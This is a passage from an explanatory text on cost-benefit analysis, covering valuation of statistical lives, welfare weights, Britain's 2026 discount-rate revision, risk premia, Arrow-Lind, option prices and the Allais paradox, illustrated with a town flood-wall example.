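People also promise more than they pay. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared promises with real payments across 28 studies in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. The median promise was 1.35 times the payment, and a few were many times higher. It matters even more whether a town asks residents what they would pay to keep the view or what they would accept to lose it. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) found that the second figure averaged about seven times the first. The gap was widest for things people don't normally buy, which are what analysts most need surveys for.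 Analysts mostly use willingness to pay even when the plan takes something away, which makes losses look small.

Wellbeing valuation avoids asking about money at all. Researchers ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and estimate how the ratings vary with income and with, say, aircraft noise. They then work out how much extra income would make up for the noise. Suppose satisfaction rises by β points for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, and noise lowers it by 0.1 points. For a household on £30,000 a year, the income that makes up for the noise is

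£30,000 × (e^(0.1/β) − 1)

This comes to about £3,200 a year if β is 1 and about £11,900 if β is 0.3. The price of noise therefore depends heavily on the estimated effect of income, which is hard to measure. Errors in reported income pull β down, and the tendency of cheerful people to earn more pushes it up. Since 2021, the Treasury has had a standard value of £13,000 in 2019 prices for one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

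### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure that cuts their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average the measure saves one life. The group would pay $10 million for it between them, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

The name "value of a statistical life" causes a lot of confusion. Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, an essay for Harvard's Salata Institute, that the figure is what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Almost no one would accept $10 million to be killed tomorrow or could pay that much to be saved.

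A little algebra explains why the figure works only for small risks. Let p be a person's chance of dying, w their wealth and u(w) the utility of being alive with that wealth, and count death as zero. Expected utility is then (1 − p)u(w). If the person gives up a little wealth for a little less risk and ends up exactly as well off, the rate of exchange between the two is

VSL = u(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

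where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. When p is small, it hardly affects the result. As p approaches 1 the value grows without limit, because in this simple version money is no use to the dead. The formula also predicts that richer people will pay more for safety, since they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar matters less to them.

Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from wages. If roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers and run an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000, they are accepting that risk at a rate of $10 million per statistical life. But some of the extra pay may be for other hardships, such as working in the rain. People who choose the job may also mind danger less than most, and they may not know the odds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for years used a value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, drawn from 26 studies,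 21 of them about wages.

Agencies normally use the same value of a statistical life for everyone. In the early 2000s, the EPA tried a value 37% lower for people over 70 in some analyses. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it in 2003. But a single value has the odd result that giving a frail person a few more months counts for as much as saving a child.

### Counting a poorer household's pound for more

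Under the British welfare weight, £1 for a household on half the median income counts as about £2.50. The weight's exponent of 1.3 measures how fast an extra pound loses utility as people get richer. With an exponent of 0, every pound would count equally, and with an exponent of 1, a pound would count twice as much for someone with half the income.

Economists estimate the exponent in several ways, including from surveys of life satisfaction. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent study for the Treasury, puts the plausible range at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25. Across that range, the weight at half the median runs from 2 to about 2.8. These weights differ less from each other than any of them does from the weight of 1 used in an unweighted sum.

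Weights can change the town's choice. Suppose again that the riverside gets all the protection and that the riverside and the hillside each pay half the cost of whichever wall the town builds. Compared with the low wall, the high wall leaves the riverside 47 better off (another 72 of expected damage prevented, less 25 in extra cost) and the hillside 25 worse off. Without weights, the high wall's net benefit is 22 higher. If a hillside pound counts for more than 1.88 riverside pounds (47 ÷ 25), the low wall is better than the high one. With the British exponent, that happens once riverside incomes are about 1.6 times hillside incomes. Once they are a little over 1.9 times, building nothing is best.

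The town could also have riverside residents pay the whole cost. Every figure in the sum would then carry the same weight, and the high wall would come out ahead whatever the incomes were.

The usual argument against weights is that a government that wants to help poorer households can tax richer ones and hand over cash, so it may as well choose projects for their total value and leave redistribution to the tax system. Take a plan that costs a household on the median income £1 and gives a household on half the median 41p. With a weight of 2.46 on the poorer household's gain, the plan breaks even. But if the tax and benefit system loses 30p of every pound it moves, it could give the poorer household the same 41p by taking only 59p from the richer one, and neither would be worse off than under the plan.

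This is a good reason not to build bad roads in poor towns. It is a much weaker reason to ignore who loses from a particular plan, because the cash transfer usually isn't on offer. The same problem bothered Hicks about compensation that never gets paid. A more practical objection is that analysts often can't tell who ends up with the benefit. If the wall protects rented houses and landlords raise the rent to match, the gain goes to the landlords and should be weighted as theirs.

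Weights can also adjust for the same income difference twice. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, a household on half the median income would value a statistical life at $5 million when a median household values it at $10 million. Multiplying the poorer household's figure by a weight of 2.46 gives $12.3 million. But an agency that uses $10 million for everyone has already doubled that household's figure, and applying the weight as well would give $24.6 million.

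Freeman and Groom found that British officials use the weights inconsistently, and recommended that they use them as a matter of course.

### A pound sixty years from now

Analysts first remove general inflation from future amounts, then discount them. A benefit of $1 million in 60 years is worth $1,000,000 ÷ (1 + r)⁶⁰ today, where r is the discount rate. This is about $305,000 at 2%, $170,000 at 3% and $17,000 at 7%.

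There are two main ways to choose the discount rate, r. One is based on how much less society values a pound later than a pound now. The other uses the return the money would have earned in the private sector, on the view that a public project should do at least as well. The second usually gives a higher rate. HM Treasury used the private return until 2003, then switched to society's time preference.

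The United States has used both. The Office of Management and Budget sets the rates for federal regulators in Circular A-4. The 2003 version told agencies to show their results at 3%, roughly what savers had earned on government bonds, and at 7%, roughly the return on private capital before tax. In November 2023, under President Biden, the office replaced both with a single rate of 2% for effects in the next 30 years, based on three decades of bond yields after inflation. The revision also allowed agencies to use welfare weights, with an exponent of 1.4. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and bring back the earlier version, with its 3% and 7% rates. A rule that costs $100,000 now and brings $1 million in 60 years passes easily at a constant 2%, but under the reinstated circular it passes at 3% and fails badly at 7%.

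Changing the discount rate can also change the ranking of plans. Suppose the town's analyst used 3%, and all the flood damage would come 30 years from now. At about 4.3% the low wall becomes better than the high one, and above about 4.8% neither is worth building. At 7% the present value of the damage the high wall is expected to prevent falls from 156 to about 50, half the wall's cost.

#### The British rate and its revision

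Until October 2026 the standard British rate was 3.5%, from a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg + L

δ is impatience, the preference for having things sooner just because they are sooner, and the Treasury set it at 0.5%. Growth in consumption per person, g, was 2%. The exponent μ has the same role as the one in the welfare weights, and the Treasury set it at 1. L was a 1% allowance for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals leave out.

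The term μg is a welfare weight applied across time, because people in the future will probably be richer. With growth of 2% a year, they will be about 3.3 times as rich in 60 years, and this term alone makes a pound to them count as 30p. The weights for people alive today use an exponent of 1.3, which would count a pound to someone 3.3 times as rich as only 21p. Freeman and Groom thought μ and this exponent should match, and recommended 1.25 for both.

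The Treasury had asked them to find out whether 3.5% undervalued the long-term benefits of large investments, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). They cut growth to 1.5%, since the old figure came from the years 1949 to 1999. They also took off 0.5% for the small chance of an economic disaster, which makes it worth putting more by for the future. This gives

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

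They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, guidance in other countries, and a survey of experts and officials. Then they added 1% for risk, to reach 3%. The 1% is a compromise between about 0.5%, based on welfare models, and about 1.9%, based on financial markets. For projects that bring the largest benefits when society is worst off, such as pandemic preparedness, they proposed 1.5%.

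For later years, Freeman and Groom recommended lower discount rates, 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, so the right rate is uncertain, and that uncertainty lowers the effective rate. If the rate over the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, then £1 in 100 years is worth either 37p or less than 1p today. The average is about 19p, the same as at a steady rate of 1.7%, which is well below the 3% midpoint of the two rates. The old British rates also fell with time, from 3.5% to 3% and then 2.5%. A benefit of £1 million in 60 years was worth about £147,000 under the old schedule and would be worth about £196,000 under the proposed one.

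The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the headline discount rate to 3% as part of plans to increase investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and it changed the Green Book on 28 October. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. £1,000 five years from now counts as £863 under the new rate, up from £842. With a fixed budget, a lower rate mainly moves long-lived projects up the list, because it gives the government no extra money to invest.

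It also makes long-lived costs look bigger. Britain has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty on the Chagos Islands, and a member of parliament asked how the new rate affected the cost. The minister answered in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) that the payments had not changed and still averaged £101 million a year in today's money. Only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed. The present value of a constant annual payment of that size would rise by about 15%, from £2.9 billion under the old schedule to £3.3 billion under the one Freeman and Groom recommended.

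The most contested part of the discount rate is δ. At 0.5% a year, it takes about a quarter off the value of anything that happens in 60 years, only because it happens later. In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called it indefensible to treat future generations this way. The Treasury responded by making officials repeat long appraisals with δ at zero. Freeman and Groom would drop this repeat calculation. They think the government should state one view of social welfare, and that officials should show the undiscounted benefits year by year so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Using one rate stops departments from picking whichever one suits their project. But Freeman and Groom also say that long-term appraisals are extremely sensitive to the rate, and a minister who sees results at only one rate won't know whether the ranking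 of plans depends on it.

### When the analyst leaves a blank

In January 2026, in its analysis of a new regulation, the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The agency wrote that it would keep estimating emissions but would not value the health effects until it was confident enough in its modelling. It argued that earlier analyses had relied too much on single estimates and conveyed too little of the uncertainty. It was particularly critical of "benefit-per-ton" figures, which put a standard value on each ton of pollution when detailed modelling isn't feasible.

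That criticism has some merit, because a ton of soot upwind of a city harms more people than a ton over open country, and an average value per ton hides the difference. But reporting the benefit in tons instead is hard to defend. Readers can learn almost nothing about health from tonnage until someone estimates how many people breathe the pollution and what it does to them. The costs of a rule will still appear in dollars while its main benefit appears in tons, and Robinson argues that readers will treat the missing dollar figure as zero. Robinson also doubts that better estimates will arrive soon, because the agency has lost many of its staff and much of its budget.

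The earlier estimates were far from zero. For the national standard for fine particles, the agency's central estimate for 2032 was about $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits, including at least 2,000 deaths avoided. When it announced the standard in 2024, the agency had also given upper figures of 4,500 deaths avoided and $46 billion in net benefits. The upper figures are about twice the central ones, which is a lot of uncertainty, but both benefit estimates are far above the cost.

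A switching value is how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The analyst calculates it, then asks whether the benefit could plausibly be that large. At $10 million per statistical life, the particle standard justifies its cost if it prevents 59 deaths a year, about 3% of the low estimate. The analyst can judge whether that is plausible without settling how deadly particles are at low concentrations. The test is less helpful when the switching value falls in the middle of the plausible range, because the decision then depends on the benefit's actual size, which is uncertain.

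The same test works for a benefit that has never had a price. The town's high wall beats the low wall by £22 million if the view is left out. If the high wall would spoil the view from 4,000 homes and the low wall would spoil it much less, the choice changes when the extra loss is worth more than £22 million. That is £5,500 a home, or about £200 a year for 60 years. Councillors who can't say what a view is worth may still be confident about whether it is worth more than that. The low wall is probably the better choice if homes with a view sell for £20,000 more, and the high wall if they sell for £2,000 more.

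The UK government tells officials to calculate switching values, and lets them use cost-effectiveness analysis where they can't put a money value on the benefits. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares plans by their cost per unit of the same benefit, such as a life saved or a hectare of wetland. It works well for comparing two ways of restoring wetland, but it can't rank a wetland against a clinic because their benefits are measured in different units.

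### Weighing objectives without a price

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out another approach in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In multi-attribute utility, the decision-maker scores each plan on each objective, from 0 for the worst outcome in play to 1 for the best, and then weights the scores. In the simplest version, with two objectives, the utility of a plan is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂

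where u₁ and u₂ are the scores and the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1.

Suppose the council cares about the view and the town's expected cost, which is construction plus remaining flood damage. The expected cost is £156 million with no wall, £122 million with the low wall and £100 million with the high wall. If the most expensive option scores 0 and the least expensive scores 1, the low wall scores 34 ÷ 56, or 0.61. The councillors score the view at 1 with no wall, 0.8 with the low wall and 0 with the high wall.

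To set the weights, the decision makers imagine the worst case on both objectives, a cost of £156 million and no view, and ask which they would rather fix. If they would fix the cost first and think restoring the view is worth a bit under half as much, the weights are about 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for the view.

| Plan | Cost score | View score | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
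| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wall | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Low wall | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| High wall | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The high wall scores higher with the first pair of weights and the low wall with the second. The councillors never named a price for the view, but their weights imply one. If a weight of 0.7 corresponds to £56 million, the first pair's 0.3 for the view corresponds to £24 million. With the second pair, the view is worth about £37 million. The high wall is the better choice if the view is worth less than £27.5 million, and the low wall if it is worth more. So when money is one of the objectives, the method is close to cost-benefit analysis. The main difference is that the price comes from the councillors' judgement and not from what residents would pay. This removes the advantage that richer residents have in a willingness-to-pay study, but it gives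 a few councillors a lot of power over the answer.

Adding up the scores is legitimate only under a condition that Keeney and Raiffa spell out. Offer the councillors two gambles. In one, a coin toss gives them either the best result on both objectives or the worst on both. In the other, it gives them the best cost with the worst view, or the worst cost with the best view. The simple formula scores both gambles at 0.5. Councillors who would pay to avoid the chance of losing on both need an extra term:

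u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

In this version the weights no longer have to add up to 1, and the last term shows how the value of a good result on one objective depends on whether the other went well or badly.

People often make the mistake of setting the weights before they know the range of outcomes. "Cost matters more than the view" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how much of each is being compared. Suppose an engineer adds a bad plan with an expected cost of £212 million and no effect on the view's range. This widens the cost scale from £56 million to £112 million and raises the low wall's cost score from 0.61 to 0.80. If the councillors keep their weights of 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for the view, the low wall now scores 0.80 overall and beats the high wall's 0.70, although neither wall has changed. To keep the same price on the view, they would have to raise the weight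 on cost to about 0.82.

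## Reducing a spread of outcomes to one figure

The analyst now has a money total for each plan in each possible future. The town's expected net benefits, 56 for the high wall and 34 for the low one, are averages of those totals. An average treats a sure loss of £10 million and a 1% chance of losing £1 billion as equally bad. Most people would consider the 1% chance worse, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers collect more in premiums than they pay out in claims. Averaging utilities instead, then converting the result back into money, gives a figure that accounts for this aversion to risk.

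### From money to utility and back

Suppose the town's wealth before any flood damage is 500, in £ millions of present value, and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, so a given loss hurts more the poorer the town already is. For the town without a wall, the calculation goes like this:

1. Work out the town's wealth in each future. A high hazard does 300 of damage and leaves 200. A low hazard does 60 and leaves 440.
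2. Convert each amount to utility: ln 200 = 5.298 and ln 440 = 6.087.
3. Average the utilities: 0.4 × 5.298 + 0.6 × 6.087 = 5.771.
4. Find the sure amount of wealth that has this utility: e^5.771 ≈ 321.

The 321 is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount the town would judge as good as its gamble. Its expected wealth is 344. The difference of 23 is the risk premium, the expected wealth the town would give up to eliminate the risk.

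| Plan | Wealth, high hazard (0.4) | Wealth, low hazard (0.6) | Expected wealth | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wall | 200 | 440 | 344 | 321 | 23 |
| Low wall | 270 | 450 | 378 | 367 | 11 |
| High wall | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Compared with building nothing, the high wall is now worth 79 and the low wall 46. Both figures are higher than the expected net benefits, and the high wall's lead has grown from 22 to 33.

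For small risks there is a shortcut that needs only the average and the variance (the average squared distance from the average):

risk premium ≈ ½ × η × variance ÷ expected wealth

Here η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is also the exponent in the British welfare weights and μ in the Ramsey rule. Logarithmic utility has η = 1, and for other values u(w) = w^(1−η) ÷ (1−η). Without a wall, the variance of the town's wealth is 13,824, so with logarithmic utility the shortcut gives a risk premium of ½ × 13,824 ÷ 344, or about 20. The exact premium is 23.

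The shortcut is much less accurate when the possible loss is a large part of what someone has. In an example from a chapter on uncertainty in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a household consumes 100 in a normal year but has a 20% chance of a flood that leaves it with 10. With η at 1.2, the certainty equivalent is 57.5, so the household would pay 42.5 to remove a risk whose expected damage is only 18. The risk premium is therefore 24.5, but the shortcut gives about 9.5.

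That example assumes the household must absorb the whole loss in one year. If it could borrow and spread the loss over ten years, at 9 a year, it would pay only about 5% more than the expected damage. So before adding a large risk premium to a flood scheme, an analyst needs to know how many households have insurance or savings.

The choice of η is also disputed. According to the OECD, people's private decisions often imply values above 10, experiments tend to give about 1, and a study of the British insurance market gave about 1.5. Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) gives one reason to be cautious about the high values. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If expected utility explains this refusal, the same person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.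 Nobody is that cautious, so people must refuse small bets for some other reason, and an η estimated from those refusals is too high to use for a flood.

Freeman and Groom also point out that this one number describes four things: how much society dislikes risk, inequality between people and inequality between generations, and how much it wants to save against bad times. They see no theoretical reason why a single value should suit all four, and they keep it for convenience. For the town, η = 2 gives certainty equivalents of 297 with no wall, 355 with the low wall and 400 with the high wall, so the order of the plans stays the same.

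### The plan that looks riskiest

Judged by net benefit alone, the high wall looks like the riskier plan, because its net benefit is either 200 or −40, while the low wall's is either 70 or 10. An analyst might adjust for this risk by treating each wall's net benefit as a gamble on top of a safe 344. With logarithmic utility, the high wall is then worth 40 and the low wall 33. With η = 2, the high wall is worth 25 and the low wall 32, so the analyst recommends the low wall.

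But the town has either 200 or 440, not a safe 344. The high wall gains 200 in the future where the town would otherwise have 200, and loses 40 in the future where it would otherwise have 440. If the analyst uses the town's actual wealth in each future, raising η from 1 to 2 increases the wall's value from 79 to 103, whereas the mistaken method lowered it from 40 to 25.

Taken alone, house insurance is a bad bet in which the policyholder usually loses the premium and occasionally wins a large sum. It makes sense because the payout comes when the house has burned down.

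The shortcut formula extends to this case. Write NB for a plan's net benefit and Y for the wealth its bearers would have without the plan. For small risks, the plan is worth about

E[NB] − ½ × (η ÷ E[Y]) × Var(NB) − (η ÷ E[Y]) × Cov(NB, Y)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two amounts tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For the high wall the sum is 56 − 20 + 40 = 76, close to the exact 79. It subtracts 20 for the spread in the wall's own net benefit and adds 40 because the benefit comes when the town needs money.

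Suppose the town could instead build a concert hall that has a 0.4 chance of success, whether or not the river floods, and brings a net benefit of 200 if it succeeds and −40 if it fails. The hall and the high wall would have identical rows in a table of net benefits. Yet the hall raises the town's certainty equivalent from 321 to only about 359, about half as much as the wall does.

A plan that pays out in bad times can be worth having even if it loses money on average. In another of the OECD's examples, a farmer can invest in flood defences that gain £350 if there is a flood, which has a probability of 0.2, and lose £100 if there isn't, giving an expected loss of £10. The farmer earns £4,000 in a flood year and £5,000 otherwise, so the defences pay out when income is low. By the formula, they are worth buying if η is above about 0.86.

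So a plan's risk has to be judged together with everything else faced by the people who bear it, which requires knowing who they are. The calculation for the town treats it as a single household with pooled wealth. If riverside residents bear the flood damage alone, they lose a larger share of their wealth, and the true risk premium is higher than 23.

### When a government can ignore risk

Governments run thousands of projects and spread the costs over millions of taxpayers. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government can therefore evaluate its projects by expected value alone. Economists call this result the Arrow-Lind theorem.

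If n people share a gamble equally, each person's share has 1/n² of the variance, so each person's risk premium is 1/n² of what one person would need to bear the whole gamble. The n premiums add up to 1/n of that amount, which approaches zero as n grows.

Suppose the town has no flood risk and 10,000 households with £50,000 each. If they share the concert hall's gamble, the total risk premium is about £13.8 million, which takes away about a quarter of the hall's expected gain of £56 million. If all of Britain's roughly 28 million households had £50,000 each and shared the gamble, the total premium would be about £5,000.

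Freeman and Groom take the theorem's conditions from a 1977 paper by Lucien Foldes and Ray Rees:

- The government takes all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes on the net result through taxes.
- The net result is independent of what each person's income would be without the project.
- Each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

A flood wall does not meet the condition about benefits, because the government can spread the wall's cost over all taxpayers but only the people who live by the river benefit from the avoided damage. If the government fully compensated flood victims out of national taxes, the town would bear almost no risk with or without the wall, so the high wall would be worth its expected net benefit of 56. Without such compensation, the high wall is worth 79 to the town, and an appraisal that ignores risk undervalues it by 23.

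Many public projects don't meet the condition about income. A commuter railway, for example, carries more passengers when the economy is booming. Spreading the project across n taxpayers doesn't remove this part of the risk. It divides the covariance between each person's share and their income by n, but the total across all n people stays the same. Deborah Lucas, whom Freeman and Groom quote, wrote in 2014 that the assumption of no such risk is "clearly violated for many if not most" government investments.

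The last condition fails for effects that everyone feels in full. For example, if a pandemic programme might not work, a larger population doesn't reduce anyone's chance of catching the disease.

Freeman and Groom conclude that the Arrow-Lind theorem is now hard to support as a general rule, though they treat this as a question of evidence about how closely public benefits follow the economy. One of their survey respondents disagreed, writing, "HM Treasury clearly does not believe in Arrow-Lind, I do." The theorem still holds up well for costs such as bridge repairs and court cases, which vary for reasons unrelated to national income, so analysts need only get their expected values right.

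### Putting risk into the discount rate

Analysts can allow for the remaining risk either by converting each future benefit to a certainty equivalent and discounting it at a risk-free rate, or by keeping the expected benefit and raising the discount rate. The American guidance of 2023, since revoked, preferred certainty equivalents, while British and other European officials have mostly adjusted the rate.

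The two methods can be made to agree. With a riskless rate of 2% and 1% added for risk, an expected £100 in ten years is worth 100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about £74. Replacing the £100 with a certainty equivalent of £90.70 and discounting at 2% gives the same answer. For an expected £100 in 60 years, the extra 1% implies a certainty equivalent of only about £56. Adding a fixed amount to the rate therefore treats risk as building up every year. This may be reasonable for rail traffic, which depends on decades of economic growth, but it is wrong for the town's hazard, because the town will learn everything about it in year 10.

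Raising the discount rate to account for risk also makes risky future costs look smaller than they should. The OECD gives the example of a nuclear power station, using illustrative figures from the early 2000s, that produces electricity for about 40 years and then has decommissioning costs over a long period. Its net present value is positive only at discount rates between 2.25% and 5.25%. The station therefore fails at a constant riskless rate of 2% but passes if an analyst adds one percentage point for risk, because the higher rate reduces the present value of the decommissioning costs by more than it reduces the present value of the electricity sales. An uncertain future cost that is unrelated to national income should not be discounted more heavily because of its risk.

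The usual formula for the rate is

discount rate = riskless rate + β × price of risk

Beta (β) measures how strongly a project's benefits move with the economy or, in the financial version, with the stock market. A beta of zero means no connection, and a beta of one means the benefits are as exposed as the whole market. The price of risk is the extra yearly return that investors or society require for a beta of one.

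Freeman and Groom put the beta of an average public project at 0.4 to 0.5, based on the share prices of companies in similar sectors and on investment trusts that own British schools and hospitals. They take a price of risk of 4.0% to 4.5%, somewhat below the stock market's premium for risk. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.45 × 4.25%, or about 1.9%, the market-based figure behind their 1% allowance for risk.

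A calculation based on people's dislike of uneven consumption gives a much smaller addition. For a benefit in ten years that is expected to be £100 million and will probably fall between £50 million and £150 million, the addition can't exceed 0.22%, even if the benefit moves in perfect step with the economy. The addition is small because consumption per person doesn't vary much from year to year. Economists have argued since the 1980s about why shares pay so much more than such models predict, a problem known as the equity premium puzzle.

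#### One rate or many?

In theory each project should have its own beta. Christian Gollier, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, argued in 2026 that using a single discount rate for all projects does as much harm as permanently losing 15% to 45% of consumption. Public investment is only a few per cent of national income in most rich countries, so a loss that large would presumably have to come from using one rate for private investment as well.

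Freeman and Groom cite a 2023 survey in which Gollier and colleagues asked experts for discount rates on different kinds of project. Most agreed with Gollier that the rate should vary with risk, but they didn't vary it much. Their median rate for railways was 3%, only one point above the riskless rate, although Gollier and colleagues estimate that railways have a beta above 2. With the experts' own price of risk, 2%, that beta would give a rate of at least 6%. Rail benefits of £1 million in 30 years are worth about £412,000 today at 3% and £174,000 at 6%, so the difference in rates could decide whether a line gets built.

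In Freeman and Groom's survey, 11 of 12 academic experts wanted the allowance for risk to vary by project, compared with three of 12 government respondents. Some respondents feared that departments would argue for whichever category had the lowest rate. Norway let its officials vary the rate from 1999 to 2014, then stopped, partly because sectors applied the rule differently. Beta has also been a poor guide to which shares earn higher returns. Freeman and Groom therefore advised the Treasury to use one allowance for nearly all projects.

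They also wanted to take some things out of the discount rate. The old British allowance of 1% for catastrophes covered the chance that a project becomes obsolete, which belongs in the forecast of its benefits. It also covered disasters, which can move the rate in either direction. The chance of an economic collapse lowers the rate, but the chance of a disaster that leaves nobody alive should raise it, because there would be no one to save for.

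### Projects that pay off in a disaster

The main exception is what Freeman and Groom call social insurance, meaning projects that pay off when society is worst off. They proposed a discount rate of 1.5% for these projects, half a percentage point below the riskless rate of 2%.

In one example, two projects are each expected to bring £100 million in ten years' time if the economy behaves normally. There is a 2% chance of a severe economic collapse. The first project would then lose £200 million, because its costs are fixed and its customers would be gone. The second would bring £500 million, because it protects people. Taking the collapse into account, the expected benefits are £94 million for the first project and £108 million for the second.

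The gap in value is wider than that, because a pound is worth more to people who have become poor. In this model, Freeman and Groom calculate a discount rate of 3.01% for the project that fails in the collapse and 1.65% for the one that helps, which gives present values of about £70 million and £92 million. At a rate of 3%, the protective project would be worth only about £80 million. Without the chance of a collapse, the two projects would have the same rate and the same value, so the difference between them depends on the 2% probability of a collapse, which nobody can measure well.

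Actuaries took up the idea quickly. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, lists flood defences among its examples of social insurance. Freeman and Groom's own definition is narrower, because it requires a project to deliver its benefits during a large fall in national consumption. Protection against the largest terrorist attacks would qualify, but flood defences for one town would not, because a local flood wouldn't noticeably reduce national consumption and is as likely in a boom as in a slump.

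The town's wall is therefore insurance for the town but probably not for the country. Its insurance value belongs in the town's certainty equivalent, and lowering the discount rate as well would count that value twice. A lower rate is easier to justify for a barrier protecting a capital city, since a flood there could damage the whole economy.

A department that wants to build a wall could be tempted to use a lower discount rate, because that raises the wall's estimated benefit. If all the town's flood damage would come 30 years from now, cutting the rate from 3% to 1.5% would raise the present value of the damage the high wall is expected to prevent from 156 to about 242. Freeman and Groom foresaw this temptation and wanted departments to get the Treasury's explicit permission before using the lower rate.

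### Paying before or after the uncertainty resolves

Another way to value a plan under uncertainty is to estimate what people would pay for it in each possible future and average the amounts, weighted by probability. If the town knew that the hazard was high, it would pay up to 300 for complete protection, and if it knew that the hazard was low, it would pay up to 60. The average, 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 60 = 156, is the expected surplus. If the town had to agree to one sure payment before knowing the hazard, it would pay up to 500 − 321 = 179, which economists call the option price.

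*Cost-Benefit Analysis Under Uncertainty* (Daniel Graham, 1981) sets out the relation between these measures. The two can rank plans in opposite orders. For example, identical farming households in a valley might each earn £10,000 in a dry year and £30,000 in a wet one, with each equally likely. A reservoir would add £10,000 to each household's income in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. A road to market would add £11,000 in a wet year, when there is a surplus to sell, and nothing in a dry one.

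The expected surplus is £5,000 for the reservoir and £5,500 for the road, so on this measure the road is better. To find the option price P of the reservoir with logarithmic utility, set the household's expected utility with the reservoir and the payment equal to its expected utility without either:

½ ln(20,000 − P) + ½ ln(30,000 − P) = ½ ln(10,000) + ½ ln(30,000)

This gives a P of about £6,970. The same calculation for the road gives a lower figure, about £2,260, because the household would have to pay for it in dry years too, when it has only £10,000 and the road doesn't help.

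| Plan | Gain in a dry year | Gain in a wet year | Expected surplus | Option price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reservoir | £10,000 | £0 | £5,000 | £6,970 |
| Road | £0 | £11,000 | £5,500 | £2,260 |

Suppose each plan would cost every household £5,200 a year. An analyst using expected surplus would approve the road and reject the reservoir, and one using option prices would do the reverse. If households must pay the same charge every year, the option price gives the right answer, because the reservoir leaves them better off than before and the road leaves them worse off.

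The answer changes if an outside insurer offers households fair odds, so that they can swap their uncertain income for its average. With the reservoir they would have £25,000 every year before paying the charge, and with the road £25,500. The road is then better by £500, which is also the difference in expected surplus.

Graham concluded that the option price is the right measure when similar people all face the same bad state, as in a drought. When misfortune hits only some of them, as with house fires, they can pool the risk, so a measure that lets payments vary between states is better. Graham found no general case for expected surplus, though it is the easiest of the measures to calculate from ordinary market data.

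Option value is the difference between the option price and the expected surplus. It is about £1,970 for the reservoir and −£3,240 for the road. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod argued that people would pay something to keep a park open in case they ever wanted to visit, and economists at first expected this extra amount to be positive for anyone who dislikes risk. Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972 that it can be positive or negative. Option value differs from the similarly named value of keeping choices open until more information arrives.

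### Objections to expected utility

All of these calculations assume that people should maximise expected utility. The best-known objection comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, of which one will be drawn at random, and four possible prize lists:

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £1m | nothing | £1m | nothing |
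| 2 to 11 | £1m | £5m | £1m | £5m |
| 12 to 100 | £1m | £1m | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer A, £1 million for certain, to B, an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, because A is certain to make them millionaires. Many of the same people prefer D, a 10% chance of £5 million and otherwise nothing, to C, an 11% chance of £1 million and otherwise nothing, because the chances feel much alike and £5 million is a lot more than £1 million. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u(£1m) is greater than 0.10 × u(£5m) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller. Together, the choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that mixing two gambles in the same way with a third doesn't change which one a person prefers.

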